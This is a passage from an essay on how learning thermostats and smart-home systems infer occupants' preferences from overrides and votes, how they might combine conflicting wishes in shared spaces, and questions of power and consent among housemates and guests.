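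The learned model was too simple for some households. It linked temperature only to price, although people also considered the weather, their activities and who was at home. One woman came home to an overheated house and guessed that the software had learned to keep it warm at that price. Another wanted the house cooler at night whatever the heating cost. More adjustments could not have taught the software these preferences, because it could not represent them.

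### How soon people override

Much larger datasets show how quickly people respond when they do correct a thermostat. Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, used data from 27,764 ecobee thermostats whose owners had agreed to share it. The data included setpoints, indoor temperatures and motion-sensor readings at five-minute intervals. The main analysis covered 1,410 homes whose owners said they lived alone.

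For each manual change, they measured how long the occupant had been at home since the previous setpoint change, whether manual or automatic. They treated this delay as the time it took to become uncomfortable, and the size of the manual change as the degree of discomfort. They included only changes made within two hours, reasoning that people have adapted to a new temperature by then.

They then fitted a curve to the median delay, the time by which half of the overrides of a given size had happened. For changes that turned the heating up, the curve is:

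median delay in minutes = 34.8 × exp(−0.074 × size of the change in °F)

Each additional degree shortens the delay by about 7%. For air conditioning, the curve starts at 32.2 minutes and falls by about 8% per degree. These are the medians from the records themselves, in minutes:

| | 2 °F change | 8 °F change |
|---|---|---|
| Heating, one-person homes | 28 | 15 |
| Heating, all homes | 30 | 17 |
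| Cooling, one-person homes | 28 | 15 |
| Cooling, all homes | 29 | 18 |

The model describes only occupants who overrode a temperature change, not those who put up with it, so it does not predict how many people will override one. Suppose a system makes 100 homes 2 °F cooler in winter. If ten occupants override it within two hours, the model predicts that about five of them will do so in the first 28 minutes. If 60 override it, the figure is about 30. The model does not predict which case will occur, which is a serious limitation for utilities that adjust thermostats remotely, one of the uses Kane and Sharma had in mind.

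The size of an override is also an uncertain measure of discomfort. Some people wrongly believe that a thermostat works like a valve, so that setting it higher heats the room faster. An impatient person with this belief would act sooner and make a bigger change, even if they were no colder than anyone else. Kane and Sharma discuss this belief but cannot separate its effect from that of discomfort.

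In the records from one-person homes, more than half of the manual changes overrode an earlier manual change rather than an automatic one, so people were often correcting themselves. They may have misjudged what temperature would feel comfortable, or changed what they were doing. A learning system that treats the first adjustment as a clear preference will therefore often learn a setting that the same person is about to reverse.

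### Overrides and missing energy savings

In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (2022), Brandon, Clapp and colleagues report an 18-month test of whether connected thermostats save energy when people can easily override them. They randomly assigned 1,385 Californian households to receive a free Honeywell thermostat or keep their old one. Installation succeeded in 73% of the homes assigned a new thermostat.

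Occupants set the Honeywell thermostat's schedule themselves, whereas a Nest infers its schedule from behaviour. The Honeywell software learned how quickly the house warmed and cooled. Occupants could change the temperature from a phone, and the app compared their settings with those of similar households. If an override would save energy, it also offered to make the change permanent.

Two versions of the statistical analysis give the following changes in energy use for homes that installed the thermostat. The 95% intervals in brackets follow from the published standard errors.

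| Analysis | Electricity | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred model | −0.1% (−3.9% to +3.7%) | +1.8% (−2.2% to +5.7%) |
| More detailed controls for date and time | +2.3% (−0.6% to +5.2%) | +4.2% (+0.9% to +7.6%) |

Engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3% for electricity and 4.0% for gas. Both analyses rule out a gas saving that large, but the preferred model does not rule out the predicted electricity saving. There is some evidence that gas use rose, but only in the second analysis.

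To find out why, Brandon and colleagues examined nearly four million events from 372 of the new thermostats, including scheduled changes, overrides, and times when the heating or cooling was running. Most people set a schedule on the day of installation, and the temperatures they chose broadly followed official energy-saving advice. But they overrode the schedule an average of 1.7 times a day, compared with 3.7 scheduled changes. These overrides usually made the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer, so they used up some of the energy the schedule would have saved.

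This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The old thermostats kept no such log, so nobody knows whether their owners made fewer or smaller overrides. The new thermostats' log ended in January 2013, 11 months before the energy records did, and about 95% of its observations came from Northern California. It mostly shows how people behaved in their first few months with the device.

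A more direct test looked at homes with few overrides, which should have kept their savings if overrides were what cancelled them out. Most versions of the analysis found no significant gas savings in those homes either. Schedule use was a better predictor. Homes with more scheduled changes than the median used about 10% less gas, while the rest saved none. This does not prove that scheduling caused the savings, because the researchers assigned the thermostats at random but households chose how to use them. Frequent schedulers saved no electricity.

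The new thermostats did seem to help on the 18 days when the utility asked customers to use less electricity. Homes that had one used 5.8% less on those days than they otherwise would have. So people may use easy controls to save energy when they have a particular reason to, and to get comfortable the rest of the time.

### Thermostats that hardly anyone touched

Overrides leave a record, but most of the time people do nothing. In *Genie*, Balaji, Koh and colleagues (2016) studied both overrides and inaction in a university computer science building. Genie was a web page where staff and students could control their office temperature, and 220 people registered over 21 months. It did not infer what they wanted. The wall thermostats still worked, and were the only control in offices where nobody had registered.

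In 81% of the 152 office zones studied, people used the controls fewer than five times a month. But in a survey, people rated their comfort with the wall thermostats at only 2.9 out of five, so software that treated infrequent use as a sign of satisfaction would overestimate how many people were comfortable.

The interviews help explain the difference. One person had assumed that the thermostat did not work: "I never thought it ever did anything." Another was freezing and didn't know where the thermostat was. A third had taped a folder to the ceiling to block the cold air. Others used space heaters, even in summer. These people were uncomfortable, and some had found their own ways to fix it, but a thermostat does not record such workarounds.

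Occupants had good reasons to doubt the controls. The standard slider changed the temperature by only 1 °F in either direction and didn't show the result. One thermostat often served several offices, so some people could not reach the one that controlled their room. Genie showed the actual setpoint and allowed changes of up to 3 °F in either direction. In a survey, people using Genie rated their comfort at 4.2 out of 5, but only 32 people answered, and those who liked Genie may have been more willing to respond.

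Better controls did not lead to constant use. Logs were available for 122 Genie users:

| Pattern of use | Share of users | A reason given in interviews |
|---|---|---|
| A few visits after registering | 24.6% | forgot the web address or password |
| Two months or less | 30.3% | lost interest |
| On and off for longer than two months | 23.8% | the office was usually comfortable |
| Regular use for more than six months | 21.3% | the office was often uncomfortable |

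A month without changes could mean that an occupant was comfortable or had forgotten the password. Some of the most active users kept returning because their office was regularly too warm, so frequent use did not necessarily indicate satisfaction.

A setpoint can be just as misleading when someone has changed it. One user reported that the room was at 64 °F (18 °C) although the setting was at its maximum of 73 °F. Anyone looking only at the setpoint would think the system had done what the user asked. Comments that people sent through Genie helped the building manager find stuck dampers and thermostats blocked by computers. Nobody had reported these faults before, and repairing them would help the occupants much more than a learning algorithm would.

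### Who made the change, and why

None of the large sets of records identifies who made each override. Brandon and colleagues could not tell how many people in a household used the app. Kane and Sharma reduced the problem by concentrating on people who lived alone, though a visitor might still have changed the temperature. They found almost the same delays in the full set of homes and concluded that social factors have little effect on the timing of overrides. This may be true of people who make overrides, but someone who always leaves the thermostat to a partner makes none and so has no effect on the average delay.

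Some recorded setpoint changes were not made by a person. Balaji and colleagues found thermostats whose setpoints appeared to change repeatedly in the middle of the night, and one with an impossible jump of 12 °F. They noticed these errors by inspecting the data and excluded the faulty devices. Software that learned automatically from such records could have interpreted the errors as the habits of someone who worked late.

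Records of whether anyone is home are also unreliable. Kane and Sharma cite an earlier study in which, when people were present, motion sensors of the type they used detected them only 33% of the time. Where there were gaps in detection of up to 30 minutes, Kane and Sharma assumed the person had not left. Filling longer gaps lengthens the typical delay before an override, so the medians depend partly on the cutoff they chose.

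The reason for an override is even harder to determine. Outdoor temperatures or earlier settings may make one explanation more likely, but often only the occupant can confirm it.

Still, usage records can reveal things that occupants miss. Liz repeatedly turned down an 83 °F setpoint without realising that it was part of her schedule. A log would have shown the pattern clearly, though not why she hadn't noticed it. In such cases, software can usefully point out the repeated override and let the person decide what to change.

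### Where the evidence agrees and where it conflicts

Across these records, many overrides don't show whether a system inferred correctly what people wanted. In the Californian experiment, people were overriding schedules that they had written themselves, and in the ecobee homes most overrides followed another manual change. The number of overrides could therefore fall because people have become better at setting the thermostat, even if the software has learned nothing.

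They also agree that overrides tend to increase energy use, though by less than the Californian result might suggest. In the one-person ecobee homes, 57% of manual changes in the heating season and 58% in the cooling season increased energy use, and most of the rest reduced it. A system that tried to save energy by resisting all overrides would also block many that would have saved energy.

ThermoCoach appeared to save energy and the Californian thermostats did not, but these results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. ThermoCoach did better than other ways of using a Nest, whereas Brandon and colleagues compared a new thermostat with whatever people already had. A home might use less energy with a coached Nest than with an uncoached one, but no less than it did with its old thermostat. The Californian experiment is stronger evidence about ordinary use because it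 was much larger and lasted six times as long.

Researchers disagree about whether giving people more control wastes energy. Brandon and colleagues blame easy overrides for the missing savings, but Balaji and colleagues conclude that wider control had little effect. Offices with Genie used 3.4% more energy overall and 31.6% more at weekends, and neither difference was statistically significant. But this is weak evidence that wider control doesn't waste energy, because the test couldn't distinguish even a 31.6% increase from chance. The offices also weren't randomly assigned, and people who often worked at weekends had more reason to register.

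The studies also give different impressions of how long people keep correcting a system. In the six-week Tariff Agent trial, website visits fell sharply after the first week, but participants still used the site or answered a text at least once every two and a half days on average. They received regular messages and could gain money. Genie's users got no regular prompts or reward, and about 55% of those with logs had stopped using it within two months. A six-week trial would have ended while many of them were still using it.

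## Disagreement among people who share a space

Three people share a living room. One likes it at 19 °C, another at 21 °C and the third at 24 °C. Their thermostat has a single dial and records the time and new temperature of each change, but not who made it.

### One dial, several people

If three people want 19, 21 and 24 °C, one compromise is the mean, 21.3 °C, and another is the median, or middle value, 21 °C. But a learning thermostat has only their adjustments to work from. Suppose it records eight in a fortnight, six by the person who wants 24 °C and one by each of the others. The mean of the recorded temperatures counts the 24 °C preference six times, so it is (19 + 21 + 6 × 24) / 8 = 23 °C.

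Using the median adjustment makes this worse, because the middle of the eight recorded temperatures is 24 °C. A median protects people who make fewer adjustments only if each person counts once, so the software has to know who made each adjustment.

The software may also fail to detect a disagreement. A change to 24 °C followed by a change to 19 °C could come from two people, or from one person who arrived cold and then warmed up while ironing. In the university building that Balaji and colleagues studied, one thermostat had an abnormally high number of changes because two people in a shared office wanted different temperatures and changed the setting several times a day. Judging by the log alone, one person could have made all of those changes.

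A record of temperature settings can also hide disagreement. In one of the Taiwanese families that Hong and colleagues visited, the father liked the air conditioning at 22 or 23 °C. The mother, Samantha, checked on the children before bed and raised it to about 26 °C if they were wrapped tightly in their blankets. A thermostat that learned from these settings could easily infer a shared preference for cool evenings and warmer nights. In another family, the mother kept the air conditioning at 27 °C to save energy. She thought her children still felt hot, because they went to sit in their father's room, which he kept at around 22 °C, instead of changing the setting.

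### Six rules for one room

Even a system that has all three people's preferred temperatures needs a rule for combining them. The table shows the results of six possible rules in the shared living room. The third column shows how far the room would be from each person's preferred temperature.

| Rule | Temperature | Degrees from the wishes for 19, 21 and 24 °C | Can someone gain by exaggerating? |
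|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21.3 °C | 2.3, 0.3, 2.7 | yes |
| Median | 21 °C | 2, 0, 3 | no |
| Midpoint of the two extremes | 21.5 °C | 2.5, 0.5, 2.5 | yes |
| Taking turns by day | 19, 21, then 24 °C | 2.3, 1.7, 2.7 on average | no |
| Priority for need, if the third person is ill | 24 °C | 5, 3, 0 | yes, by overstating the need |
| Fixed authority, if the first person decides | 19 °C | 0, 2, 5 | no, because the other wishes do not count |

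Many homes already follow the last rule informally. In one household, the Nest's owner wrote the schedule himself to keep his relatives' choices out of it.

Genie, the web page that Balaji and colleagues gave to office workers, accommodated everyone's working hours without compromise by keeping the heating and cooling on whenever any of them expected to be in. This used more energy, but nobody had to sit in an unheated office because a colleague had gone home. Genie could not combine temperature preferences in this way, so people were asked to be considerate and settle conflicts among themselves.

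### What lying gains under each rule

If the thermostat uses the mean of everyone's claims, the person who wants 24 °C can get it by claiming to want 32 °C, since (19 + 21 + 32) / 3 = 24. The others can exaggerate too. Suppose the thermostat accepts claims only between 15 and 30 °C. The third person claims 30, the first claims 15, and the second, who wants 21 °C, claims 18. The mean is now exactly 21 °C, and nobody can do better by changing only their own claim. Although all three lied, the room ended up at the median of the temperatures they actually want, but with other limits it might not have.

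Under the median, claiming 32 °C changes nothing, because the middle of 19, 21 and 32 is still 21. The third person can change the result only by claiming less than 21 °C, which would make the room colder. Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) survey research on such rules in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems*. The usual problem is where to put a facility, such as a library, when everyone wants it near their own house, but they point out that choosing a classroom's temperature has the same form. They call a rule "strategyproof" if nobody can gain by misreporting what they want, whatever the others report.

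The result depends on what economists call single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one favourite temperature and likes the room less the further it gets from that temperature in either direction. This reasonably describes how most people feel about heating. It would fail for someone who likes a room either cool enough to work in or warm enough to nap in, but dislikes anything in between.

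Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, proved a stronger result about rules that ask each person only for a favourite temperature, count everyone's report equally, and never pick a temperature when another would suit somebody better and nobody worse. Every such rule that is strategyproof picks the median of the reports, possibly after adding some fixed votes, always fewer than the number of people.

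Fixed votes make the median more useful in a home. If one partner wants 19 °C and the other wants 24 °C, neither preference is in the middle, but the couple can agree in advance to add a fixed vote of 21 °C. The median is then 21 °C, and neither partner can move it closer to their preference by exaggerating. If they later want 22 and 24 °C, the same rule gives 22 °C.

However, the theorem covers only one decision on one scale. Moulin noted that even the idea of a single peak does not carry over directly to choices with two dimensions, such as temperature and brightness together. The theorem also assumes that people say what they want. If the software instead infers this from how often each person turns the dial, the third person can still gain influence by turning it more often.

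### When one person suffers more

The median ignores how much each person minds being away from their preferred temperature. Chan and colleagues show that it minimizes the total distance from everyone's preferences, which in the living room is 2 + 0 + 3 = 5 degrees. But it minimizes total discomfort only if each degree bothers everyone equally. Suppose the third person has poor circulation and suffers four times as much per degree as the others. Total discomfort is then 2 + 0 + 12 = 14 at the median, 21 °C, but 5 + 3 + 0 = 8 at 24 °C.

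A majority can also leave the same person uncomfortable every day. If two people want 19 °C and a third wants 24 °C, the median is 19 °C, five degrees from what the third person wants. The midpoint, 21.5 °C, would leave everybody 2.5 degrees away. The median never leaves the worst-off person more than twice as far from their preference as the midpoint would, and this example reaches that limit. According to the survey, no strategyproof rule can guarantee better without using chance.

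A rule that uses chance can pick the lowest wish a quarter of the time, the highest a quarter of the time and the midpoint otherwise. On average, this keeps the largest gap between the setting and anyone's wish to one and a half times the smallest achievable, rather than twice. The household would have to accept random settings, including some evenings at 19 °C for the person with poor circulation.

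Asking people how much they suffer brings back the incentive to exaggerate. The system could use other evidence of need, such as a medical condition or a baby in the room, but then someone has to decide what counts. The household can partly solve this by agreeing to add fixed votes. If it adds two votes of 23 °C because of the third person's circulation, the median of 19, 21, 23, 23 and 24 is 23. Total discomfort falls from 14 to 10, and still nobody gains by lying. But the two healthier people have to agree to the fixed votes first.

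### Voting in offices

Researchers have tried some of these rules in occupied offices. *Thermovote* (Erickson and Cerpa, 2012) describes a system in which 39 people in an administrative office and a graduate student laboratory at a Californian university voted on their comfort by phone or on a website. The scale ran from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), because people agree more easily on whether they feel cold than on a number of degrees. The temperatures people named as comfortable typically differed by 3.8 °F (2.1 °C) from those at which they actually felt comfortable.

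Every ten minutes, the system averaged the votes and adjusted the setpoint to bring the average back to zero. It counted only each person's latest vote in that period. It treated anyone who had voted earlier that day but not in the current period as neutral, since people seldom reported that they were comfortable.

The first week used the building's normal settings. In the second, the office followed a schedule learned from the first week's votes, and after that people's votes controlled the temperature directly. These are the percentages who said they were satisfied or somewhat satisfied:

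| Place | How the temperature was set | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Office | normal settings, one week | 25% |
| Office | schedule learned from earlier votes, one week | 67% |
| Office | live votes, three weeks | 100% |
| Laboratory | normal settings | 0% |
| Laboratory | live votes, five months | 80% |

Live voting also used 10.1% less energy than the normal settings would have used on similar days.

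The 100% is weaker evidence that voting resolves disagreement than it appears. Under the normal settings, 76% of the people in the office had felt cool or cold, so most of them wanted the same thing, and the system warmed the office by about 2 °F. Anyone who asked them and turned up the heating could have achieved much of the improvement. Judging by the percentages, each office survey also received only about a dozen replies, and the study had no comparable office without voting over the same weeks.

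The laboratory was a better test, because at first 46% of the people there felt cold and the rest felt warm. After five months of voting, 80% were satisfied, including some of the 47% or more who still felt warmer or cooler than neutral. Erickson and Cerpa think a sense of control made people more satisfied.

The learned schedule did worse than live votes. In one part of the office, people who had been cold in the first week complained that it was too hot in the second, probably because conditions had changed. A compromise learned from old votes can go out of date even if people's preferences stay the same.

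Averaging the votes also rewarded exaggeration. Suppose three people have voted that day, and one of them now feels slightly cool while the other two are silent. An honest vote of −1 gives an average of −0.33, whereas a vote of −3 gives −1 and makes the system correct for three times as much discomfort. Erickson and Cerpa found evidence that some people inflated their votes. In one zone where most people voted "cold", enough people voted "hot" to suggest that a minority was trying to cancel out the majority. A scale with only "hot", "neutral" and "cold" would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but the system could no longer distinguish between most people being slightly warm and most people sweltering.

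People who voted more often also had more influence. Some participants voted every 15 minutes throughout the first week. A colleague who was just as uncomfortable but had meetings all afternoon would count as neutral, or would not count at all if they had not voted that day.

### Compromises learned from comfort ranges

Other systems estimate which temperatures each person would accept and look for an overlap. *Enhancing personalised thermal comfort models with Active Learning for improved HVAC controls* (2023) describes a model that predicts whether each occupant would want the room cooler, warmer or unchanged at each temperature from 24.5 to 28 °C. A temperature is in someone's comfort range if "unchanged" is the most likely answer. The system then picks the temperature that is in the most occupants' comfort ranges, or the highest such temperature if there is a tie.

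In an invented example, Ana is comfortable from 24.5 to 26 °C, Ben from 25 to 27 °C and Chloe from 26.5 to 28 °C. No temperature suits all three, but 25 to 26 °C suits Ana and Ben, and 26.5 to 27 °C suits Ben and Chloe. The rule breaks this tie by picking 27 °C, which saves on cooling but leaves Ana too hot. If the ranges stay the same, the result will be the same every day, and Ana may never learn that a tiebreak decided it.

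The room also affects how well such rules work. *Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort* (2025) compared several ways of pooling people's estimated comfort, and none satisfied more than 70% of them on average. Giving extra weight to the most dissatisfied people made them more comfortable but had inconsistent results for the group. In one test, a participant near the air outlet felt warmer than another with identical personal conditions, so changing where they sat might have helped those two more than a better formula.

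Families already accommodate different preferences in a shared space. Melissa, a mother in Hong and colleagues' study, had one son who got hot easily and another who got cold. She kept the air conditioning moderate, gave the second boy a thick blanket, and let the first point a fan at himself until he fell asleep. Then she pointed the fan at the floor. The boys didn't have to agree on a temperature, but they relied on Melissa to manage the arrangement.

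### When votes change nothing

Voting is harder to sustain across a whole campus. In *Upscaling participatory thermal sensing*, Sanguinetti, Pritoni and colleagues (2017) report on 23 months of TherMOOstat, a system at the University of California, Davis. Earlier trials had been much smaller or shorter, such as six people for six weeks or a class of 87 students for three hours. Every student and employee could use TherMOOstat, but their votes did not control anything directly. Facilities staff read them and decided what to do.

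People sent about 900 votes a month at first. The number later fell, even allowing for changes in student enrolment, although a phone version brought in more staff. Of 46 users who completed a survey, 89% expected their room to become more comfortable after they voted, and 20% expected this to happen within minutes. One complained of "ZERO response", and another planned to stop voting if nothing changed.

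The designers had anticipated some of this frustration, and the phone version warned people that a vote was not a repair request. It also showed them how others in the building had voted, so someone who was cold could learn that most of their neighbours were hot, which they could not learn from a thermostat. But staff considered a room within 2 °F of its setpoint to meet the campus standard, though they still looked for other faults such as draughts. An occupant could therefore vote every day against a temperature that the university already considered acceptable.

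Like silence, a fall in votes can mean either that people are comfortable or that they have given up. Votes in the Thermovote laboratory fell in the first month and then levelled off, and Erickson and Cerpa attribute this to a more comfortable room. At Davis, some people were evidently giving up.

### What families wanted to automate

At home, people argue about more than their own comfort. In one family that Hong and colleagues studied, Brandon, an engineer, capped the water heater at 42 °C. His wife, Ashley, found this cold and raised it to 50 °C in winter, but he turned it back down. More than once, she discovered the change only after she had undressed. She eventually gave in and got used to adjusting the heater before each shower.

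A learning water heater might settle on 46 °C, which neither of them had asked for. A smarter one could predict who was about to shower and heat the water to the temperature that person preferred. But Brandon thought it wasteful to heat water that somebody would then mix with cold, so he cared how hot the water was for her showers as well as his own. None of the rules for combining wishes covers whether his preference about her showers should count.

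The study's design sessions started from such arguments. The participants were 23 parents and 23 children aged 7 to 12. Parents drew floor plans and children drew the devices they used. Each family then marked the places where they disagreed about energy, used storyboards to reconstruct one disagreement, and designed something that might have helped. The designs were sketches that nobody built or tested.

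Several fathers wanted automation to make discussion unnecessary. Tyler, who had already linked his window sensors, fans, lights and air conditioning, said, "The best way is no communication." Samantha, the mother who checked her children's blankets, wanted central controls that would enforce an acceptable temperature range. Her son Noah proposed a robot to step in when the air conditioning needed adjusting. He thought it would work better than his mother's reminders "because it is not a person".

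Other designs gave people more information to use in disagreements. Ashley sketched an app that would show how much electricity each appliance used, because she suspected that Brandon's many gadgets were partly to blame for their bills. Eight-year-old Henry wanted the voice assistant to recognise ten voices. It understood him better than it understood anyone else in his family, so his mother had to ask him to repeat commands it had not responded to.

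Nicole, another mother, doubted that technology could settle such matters at all. "When everyone wants to control the same device, who should it listen to?" she asked. She thought a family first had to agree on when to use the air conditioning, what temperature was comfortable, and whether children could decide the temperature in their own rooms.

The members of a household have to agree on who gets a vote before a system can set the temperature to the median of their preferences. In the children's bedrooms, for example, the vote could belong to the children alone or to their parents alone. Data about how warm each person likes to be can't settle which of these is right.

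This was Nicole's argument, not a finding about all 21 families, and Tyler would presumably have rejected it. The families were also mostly from northern Taiwan, with fairly high incomes, and all had a mother and a father. The wider study does support the claim that agreements need revising as family life changes. Hong and colleagues suggest that a setting could show whose comfort it serves, an override could show who made it and why, and defaults could expire unless the family renews them.

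### When rules clash and when people do

Software can already find some conflicts before they cause trouble. Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan (2026), in *SHACR*, present a system that checks a home's automation rules and proposes repairs. It looks for three kinds of conflict:

- Two rules give the same device opposite orders. One turns the air conditioning on to cool the room, and another turns it off to save energy.
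- One rule sets off another by changing the room. A heater warms the air until a motorised window opens, the room cools, and the heater comes on again.
- A chain of physical connections links rules that seem to have nothing to do with each other. A robot vacuum crosses the hall and triggers a motion sensor, which makes the system think somebody is there, and a third rule unlocks the front door.

The last two kinds of conflict cannot be found from the text of the rules alone, because it does not include the fact that vacuums set off motion sensors. SHACR therefore stores a map of the home, including where each device is and what it affects. A language model follows the connections on this map, explains the conflict in plain language and suggests a repair, such as adding a condition or giving one rule priority. The model is not allowed to delete rules or devices. SHACR makes changes only after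 the user approves them, then checks whether the conflict is gone.

Marghalani and colleagues tested it on 203 rules in 70 simulated flats, where 88 of the rules were involved in conflicts:

| Version | Conflicting rules found, of 88 | Harmless rules wrongly flagged, of 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with only the text of the rules | 42 | 14 |
| SHACR | 70 | 20 |
| SHACR with three examples of conflicts | 79 | 20 |
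| SHACR with three conflicts and four harmless cases as examples | 79 | 0 |

The first two rows use the same language model, so the map clearly helped. The results in the last row are probably too good, because the researchers chose the harmless examples to match mistakes the system had been making. They expect less perfect results in real homes. Without examples, SHACR was weakest on conflicts that arise through a room's air or temperature, and found about half of them.

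The test didn't include people who disagreed about the rules. When rules cause a vacuum cleaner to unlock the front door, whoever wrote them will probably welcome a repair, because nobody wanted that to happen. If one parent's rule sets the air conditioning to 22 °C and the other's sets it to 27 °C, SHACR can detect the contradiction and suggest giving one rule priority. But both rules work as intended, so giving one priority favors one parent, and approval from one parent doesn't show that the other agrees.

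People can also disagree without any conflict between their rules. Brandon's cap on the water heater would pass SHACR's check if Ashley had never written a rule. Among the flats SHACR checks, the household with the fewest conflicts between rules may be one where only one person can write them.

### The power of the account holder

The account holder usually has the most control over a shared system. Hong and colleagues cite earlier research that distinguishes "pilot" users, who install the devices and choose the settings, from "passenger" users, who live with the results. They also list Geeng and Roesner's *Who's In Control?* (2019) among the studies showing that people in shared smart homes often have unequal access and influence. Guests and workers may have even less influence, and may never have agreed to the system's use.

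In one study, the husband of a participant named Heather had introduced most of the family's devices. "He is in control, and I just use them," she said. She had to use his phone to change the air-conditioning schedule. A system that learned from changes to the schedule would learn what her husband wanted, or what she was willing to ask him for.

Tyler sometimes disabled the wall control connected to the family's lights so that his wife could not switch them on through the voice assistant in the morning. She thought the assistant was broken and operated the light by hand. Hong and colleagues do not describe this as abuse, but it shows that an account holder can overrule someone who does not know a decision has been made and so has little chance to object.

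The same powers are more dangerous when held by a controlling partner, someone who uses threats, monitoring or isolation to dominate the person they live with. A controlling partner who holds the account could turn off the heating from work, lock the thermostat, or search the activity log for signs of a visitor. They may be making the room cold on purpose, not because the two disagree about what temperature is comfortable.

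Combining preferences fails in a home where one person uses the controls to punish another, and a better formula will not help. Suppose a woman wants 21 °C and her partner sets 15 °C to punish her. A system that treats his setting as an ordinary preference and averages the two will record 18 °C as a compromise, even though it leaves her 3 °C colder than she wants and carries out half the punishment.

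The median fails too, because it removes the reward for lying but doesn't stop one person from forcing another to lie. In the living room with wishes of 19, 21 and 24 °C, the third person could frighten the second into claiming 24 °C, which would raise the median from 21 to 24 °C. Chan and colleagues note that, under the median, no group can misreport its wishes in a way that benefits all its members. But a frightened person who votes against her own wishes doesn't benefit, so this guarantee doesn't cover her. Fear can also distort her overrides and her answers to questions, so those are no more reliable.

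Some features that help with ordinary disagreements could do harm in a home with a controlling partner. Hong and colleagues' proposal to show who made an override, and why, might help Ashley and Brandon talk about the water heater, but a controlling partner could use the same display to find out who had disobeyed him. Thermovote stored its votes without names, which gives some protection in an office of 20 people but none in a home of two, where the account holder knows that any vote he did not cast was his partner's.

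Designers could limit what the account holder can do through the system by setting a minimum temperature that he cannot lower and providing a wall control that he cannot disable remotely. But neither measure would make it safe for her to use the control while he is in the room.

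## Consent: who agreed to being watched and acted for

A household can settle on 21 °C even though nobody except the account holder agreed to the motion sensor in the hall. An occupant might agree to three separate things: that the system may sense them, that it may learn from what they do, and that it may act for them. Agreeing to one doesn't mean agreeing to the others, and many devices do only some of them:

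| Example | Senses people | Learns from them | Acts for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall light with a motion sensor and no memory | yes | no | yes |
| Thermostat running a landlord's fixed schedule | no | no | yes |
| Trial that studies people's routines but changes nothing | yes | yes | no |
| Learning thermostat that updates its own schedule | yes | yes | yes |

A weekend guest might welcome the hall light but object to a thermostat that records when she goes to bed. A tenant might not care about sensors but resent a schedule that cools the flat at ten.

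### What pressing a light switch permits

When a guest switches on a lamp at dusk, the system has good reason to believe she wants light, but she has not given it permission to record that. People can give permission only if they know what they are agreeing to and could refuse. The guest would press the switch whether or not the system kept a record, because otherwise she would be sitting in the dark, so the system can't tell from her action whether she accepts being recorded.

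People already distinguish between predicting what someone wants and having their consent. A café owner who has served someone tea every morning for a year can confidently predict the next order, but can't charge for a tea the customer didn't ask for.

Knowing that a system learns doesn't help much if people can't use it without teaching it. *I would have to evaluate their objections* (Cobb, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) describes a focus group participant who worried that playing music on a friend's speaker would skew what it had learned about the friend's taste. The only way to avoid this was not to play the music.

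The account holder can more plausibly be said to have agreed to everything, but only for himself. *ICO guidance on the Internet of Things* (2026), an article by the law firm Lewis Silkin, gives the hypothetical example of an owner who installs a thermostat and accepts its privacy notice. Within days, the device has a detailed picture of the whole household's routines, though only the owner accepted the notice.

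Silence sometimes counts as permission. If somebody in a meeting says "I'll open the window unless anyone minds" and nobody replies, opening it is fine, because everyone heard the question, had time to answer, and could easily object. A message on the account holder's phone that the blinds will come down in thirty seconds doesn't meet these conditions for anyone else in the room. Their silence is weak evidence that they are content, but it isn't permission, because nobody asked them.

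### When acting by default is fair

The best argument for acting without asking is that most of what an ambient system does is trivial and easy to undo. If a home made 20 small lighting changes a day and asked about each one, its occupants would face 7,300 questions a year, and they would soon say yes just to dismiss them. Asking can also delay help, since someone crossing a dark hall at night needs the light before they can reply.

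The best argument for asking first is that people can't object to something they don't know about. To undo an action, people have to notice it, realise that a system caused it, and have access to the controls. Many people don't even know about the device. Chiang, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *More than just informed*, surveyed 360 American adults, and 48% said nobody had told them how someone else's smart home device collected data.

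Lighting is usually the easiest case for acting by default. But one of Cobb's participants had smart bathroom lights that went off while somebody else was in there, and that person had to text the owner to get them back on. The owner could easily reverse the action, but the person in the dark needed a phone and the owner's number. Acting by default is much easier to defend if a wall switch always works.

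Motion sensors in offices can miss somebody who is reading or typing, and the lights go down. According to *From Sound to Occupancy* (2026), a longer delay before switching off makes this less common but keeps lights and ventilation running after people leave. The paper instead proposes a listening device that converts sound into a list of numbers once a second and sends the list to a server, which uses hours of this data to infer whether anyone is there. This might well keep the lights on for a quiet worker. But a worker who is happy for the system to control the lights may not want a microphone in the office, even one that sends no recordings.

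Door locks need different rules for locking and unlocking. If a system unlocks the front door because it wrongly infers that somebody is coming home, a thief could get in, and locking the door again won't undo the theft. The system should therefore ask before unlocking, or wait for a command. Locking the door at midnight is less risky for the people inside, but it may lock out a lodger who doesn't know the code.

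A lock's records can matter as much as its actions, because a list of every time a door opened can reveal when someone works, who may have stayed the night and how often they go out. Some of Chiang and Khan's participants dismissed this worry, and one thought it was fine "if it's just a lock", since it recorded no pictures or voices.

Health monitoring is the hardest case, because the occupant may be unable to give consent when the system needs it. A man who has fallen and hit his head can't approve a call to his daughter. He can agree beforehand, though, that the system will ask whether he is all right and call her if he doesn't answer within thirty seconds. The system can then reasonably act on his silence, because he has already decided what it should mean. This agreement wouldn't cover a weekly report to his daughter on how often he gets up at night. The report isn't urgent, so the system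 can ask him first.

### Guests, housemates and spouses

In a survey of 386 adults chosen to resemble the US population, 91% had encountered smart devices that they did not own or control. Cobb and colleagues ran the survey after five focus groups with 21 people. Most respondents didn't mind the devices. They disliked the device in 20% of their answers about particular devices in particular places. Cameras and voice assistants bothered them more than lights and thermostats did.

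They seldom raised their objections with the owner. When asked what they had done to feel more comfortable, only six people described negotiating with an owner. Some felt it wasn't their place to interfere in a friend's home, and one focus group participant thought that just raising the subject would make a person look suspicious.

The survey also asked people whether they would turn off or move a device of their own if it made someone else uncomfortable:

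| Who is uncomfortable | Yes | It depends | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone they live with | 76% | 9% | 15% |
| A visiting friend or relative | 65% | 9% | 26% |
| Someone working in the home | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| A neighbour | 29% | 16% | 55% |

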